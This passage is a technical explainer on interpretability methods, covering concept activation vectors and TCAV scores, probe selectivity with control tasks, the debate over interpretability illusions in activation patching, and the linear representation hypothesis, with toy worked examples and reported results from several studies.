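If the logit depends only on the first neuron, with gradient (1, 0), the sensitivity to "red" is 0 in version 1 but 2/3 for every image in version 2. The TCAV score in version 2 is therefore 1 for a colour that has no effect on the logit. Nicolson and colleagues measured a similarity much lower than 0.82 in version 2, but even a slight tilt towards "triangle" would give the same score, because TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities.

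The real network missed none of the green and blue striped triangles, so it doesn't require red. But it may still treat red as additional evidence for a triangle, which wouldn't cause any mistakes because every red object in version 2 is a triangle. One could test this by repainting a green striped triangle red and seeing whether the logit changes. Without such a test, we can't rule out that some of the high score reflects real use of the colour.

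*ICON decomposition* (2026) explains that a concept the model never used can look important if it is correlated with one the model did use. Methods that analyse one concept at a time can't separate the two. *ConceptBasis* (2026) gives the example of an "airplane" direction that also captures sky. It estimates all the labelled concepts in a joint regression, like the one described earlier for beards and neckties. A joint regression would work in version 2, because it has triangles that aren't red. In version 3 the concept images for "red" and "triangle" are the same, so no method can tell the two concepts apart.

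### Why "red" also means "not blue"

CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts, such as two colours, often had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the network has learned that an object has only one colour, and that its "red" vector therefore also encodes "not blue" and "not green".

The choice of reference images can give two CAVs a negative cosine even when the network represents their concepts along perpendicular directions. Suppose three neurons measure the shares of red, green and blue objects in an image. Red images are at (1, 0, 0), blue images are at (0, 0, 1), and the average reference image is at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting the reference average gives a CAV of (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) for "red" and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) for "blue", and their cosine is −0.5. With six equally common colours, the cosine would be −0.2.

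This can make a TCAV score misleading. If a class's logit depends only on the share of blue and falls as that share rises, its gradient is (0, 0, −1). The sensitivity to "red" is then 1/3 for every image, so the analyst would report that red raises the logit. Using images of grey objects as references would avoid this, as long as the network responds sensibly to grey objects.

### A vector can encode a location

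A CAV fitted to the full grid of activations has separate weights for each position in the image. Nicolson and colleagues measure how much each position matters with the spatial norm,

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_k v_{ijk}^2}$$

where $v_{ijk}$ is the CAV's weight for channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*. Where the norm is close to zero, the gradient contributes almost nothing to the sensitivity score.

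When the concept appeared on only one side of the example images, or parts of photographs were greyed out, the norms of the concept activation vector (CAV) were high where the concept had been and low elsewhere. A CAV computed from pictures with stripes on the left therefore represents "stripes on the left", even if its label is only "striped". When the examples had the concept evenly placed, the norms were uniform on average, but those of individual CAVs could still be uneven.

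CAVs that encode location can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left scored high, while those for the right often did not differ significantly from random CAVs. The ordinary CAV for "striped" also scored high, so it would not have revealed that position mattered.

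### What a probe can read and what a model uses

High accuracy can also come from the classifier itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

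| Probe | Layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The large neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it was much better at memorizing meaningless ones. The control also changes the comparison between layers, because the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

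*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorizing each word's tag is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that activations may contain the information needed to predict even random tags. Its own method scored 74% on the control task and so appeared unselective, although other tests suggested otherwise.

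A control is more informative if it preserves the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into a run where the model answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by reading only the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. The equivalent for a "horse" CAV would be to shuffle the labels only among pictures with the same background.

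Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether a model uses it, Elazar and colleagues removed the direction that a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed, as Wang and colleagues describe. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and compared the features most aligned with the probe with those that most affected the model's output. The two groups overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features from the probe-aligned group alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe had picked up some features that the model uses, but its weights alone didn't show which ones.

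Models differ in how much the directions used to read a concept also control their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the broader category a word belongs to could be read linearly in all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions had little control over the model's word predictions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that models encode which of two events causes the other, but their yes-or-no answers don't reflect it.

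TCAV goes further than a probe because its score depends on the network's output. But the score only measures how the output would change if the activation moved slightly along the vector. For the network to use the concept, the activations of real pictures must also vary along that direction, and that variation must affect the output.

### Can an intervention create the effect it measures?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can appear to meet both conditions although no part of it does. They study patching, which replaces one input's activation along a direction *v* with another input's value:

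$$a_B \rightarrow a_B + \left((a_A - a_B)\cdot v\right)v$$

Their example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first value varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

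Suppose we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in the value from an input of 5 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected direction with the dormant one. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch uses the variation in the first value to activate the second, and doesn't change the third, which normally carries the signal.

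To look for this effect in a real model, Makelov and colleagues had GPT-2 Small complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, the missing last word is "Mary". They searched for two directions that encode which name came first, one inside the feed-forward part of a layer and one in the residual stream. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect. They then removed the part of each direction that doesn't change the output of the next set of weights.

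| Direction | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped | Fall after removing the ignored part | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part | 46.7% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the feed-forward part lost most of its effect, and patching the whole feed-forward part did not move the answer towards the wrong name. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

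Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to the third hidden value in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of this direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject this direction.

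This counterexample depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is only 0.45. If we scale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch gives 5 and the direction passes, but so does the supposedly illusory direction. The network has only one output, so once we remove the ignored part, every direction that affects the output lies along the same line. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in that rotating the hidden values would make the "illusory" direction the faithful one.

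The two teams also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues interpret flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, because they routinely see much higher figures with DAS, around 85% in one study. They add that a large percentage fall in preference can be trivial, for instance if the model had almost no preference to begin with. That isn't the case here, because GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a fall of 46.7% would reduce this to roughly 6 to 1. The effect is real, but most of it disappears when the ignored part is removed. The teams agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues found a direction that flipped 70% of answers.

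Ordinary CAVs are less prone to this problem. A difference of means has no component along a direction in which all the examples have the same value. In the copying network, this difference points along (1, 0, 1), and patching along it gives the right output through the pathway the network normally uses. The risk arises when someone adjusts a vector to maximize its effect.

### The linear representation hypothesis

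Every CAV rests on the assumption that a network represents the concept as a direction. Its general form is the linear representation hypothesis, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made precise with pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The hypothesis can mean that the differences between such pairs share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes it. They prove that these three versions fit together under a suitable inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that also defines the angle between them. The ordinary dot product is one such rule. Others insert a symmetric matrix *M* that gives every vector a positive squared length:

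$$\cos_M(u, v) = \frac{u^\top M v}{\sqrt{u^\top M u}\,\sqrt{v^\top M v}}$$

The weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used for truth probes has this form, with the covariance matrix as *M*. The choice matters because a language model's output doesn't determine it. The probability of the next word depends on the dot product of the final activation λ with each word's unembedding vector γ. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change of coordinates that turns λ into $A^{-\top}\lambda$ and γ into $A(\gamma - \gamma_0)$. The new dot product is

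$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top A(\gamma - \gamma_0) = \lambda\cdot\gamma - \lambda\cdot\gamma_0$$

The last term is the same for every word, so the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between directions don't.

In the second necktie example, the true directions for "beard" and "necktie" were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. With

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

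their cosine is 0. In fact, a suitable *M* can give any two directions that aren't parallel any cosine between −1 and 1. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* adjusts CAVs to make them orthogonal, but whether two CAVs already are depends on the inner product.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, as a word's gender and language can. Their experiments on LLaMA-2 supported this, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so orthogonality is weak evidence that two concepts are independent.

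In some parts of a model, the angles between vectors have no fixed meaning. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot product. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. The cosine between two CAVs computed from queries could therefore take almost any value without changing the model's behaviour. Cosines in the residual stream are more reliable because Murphy and Brostow's argument about rescaling rules out most changes of coordinates there.

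### How much support does the hypothesis have?

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists linear directions for sentiment, political perspective, the latitude and longitude of places, and many other features. Such directions are also expected in theory because, as Braun notes, networks consist largely of linear operations, and features along straight directions pass through these with little distortion. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also attributes linear readouts to constraints in the architecture. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that directions need not run out, because the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if a model must both store and read them linearly.

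No one has shown that all features are linear, and Braun considers that claim almost certainly false for language models. One counterexample in the survey is a small recurrent network that represents a token's position by the size of its activation rather than its direction. Relations between words are not always linear either. In two language models, a linear map captured frequent pairings such as country and capital, but not rare ones such as company and chief executive.

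The weaker claim that some features are linear is hard to refute, because any feature that isn't linear can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers name the model, layer, feature, dataset and acceptable error, and state whether they claim that the feature can be read from the activations or that the model uses it. Researchers could then test whether "striped" is linear in one layer of ResNet-50, but the result would not show whether the same holds for "dotted" or in another layer.

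### When one direction isn't enough

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) shows that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. If the days are evenly spaced around the circle and each CAV contrasts one day with the average of all seven, Monday's CAV has a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday's, −0.22 with Wednesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's. Each CAV can detect its own day, but no single direction puts the days in order from Monday to Sunday. The circle lies in a plane, so it contradicts only the idea that each concept has one direction.

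It is less clear what the positions between two days on the circle mean. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" was, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. The time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to have seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle, although concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

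Some concepts may need a curved boundary. Suppose the concept examples are at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the reference examples are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference-of-means CAV is zero, even though a circle separates them. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) replaces the linear classifier with one whose boundary can be curved. Its explanations agreed better with human annotations than those from CAVs. But its class score is the share of a class's activations that fall inside the region. This shows that the concept is present in the class, not that the logit depends on it.

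Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the link to the output. They fit a function $g(a)$, which need not be linear, that measures how strongly an activation shows the concept. For a single concept, the sensitivity is

$$\frac{\nabla h(a)\cdot\nabla g(a)}{\|\nabla g(a)\|^2}$$

which estimates how much the logit *h* changes per unit of the concept. If *g* is linear, this is the ordinary sensitivity score divided by the squared length of the CAV. In the example with the circle, let $g = a_1^2 + a_2^2$ and let the logit be three times that. The formula then gives 3 at every point, as it should.

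A non-linear concept function needs stricter controls than a CAV does because it is more flexible. Hewitt and Liang's larger neural network learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm.

### What would justify a label?

An analyst should test the label given to a concept direction against rival labels. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a small language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but whether it belonged to the player about to move with 99% accuracy. A probe for "black" trained only on positions where Black is about to move would probably have looked almost perfect, and the analyst would have given it the wrong name. Testing it on positions where White is about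 to move would have revealed the mistake.

For "red" in Elements, each step of the argument needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction detects red objects | High accuracy on new images from another source | Equally high accuracy after shuffling labels among images with the same shapes |
| It encodes "red" | The activation moves along it when an object turns red, but not when its shape or position changes | "Triangle" or "not blue" predicts its responses better |
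| The network uses "red" for the class | Repainting an object changes the logit, and much less so if the analyst holds the activation's value along the direction fixed | Repainting has no effect, or holding a random direction fixed works as well |

Photographs are harder to edit than synthetic shapes, so an analyst may have to rely on examples in which related concepts are balanced. Where such examples don't exist, the CAV's label should include everything the available examples have in common. In version 3 of Elements, that label would be "red triangle".
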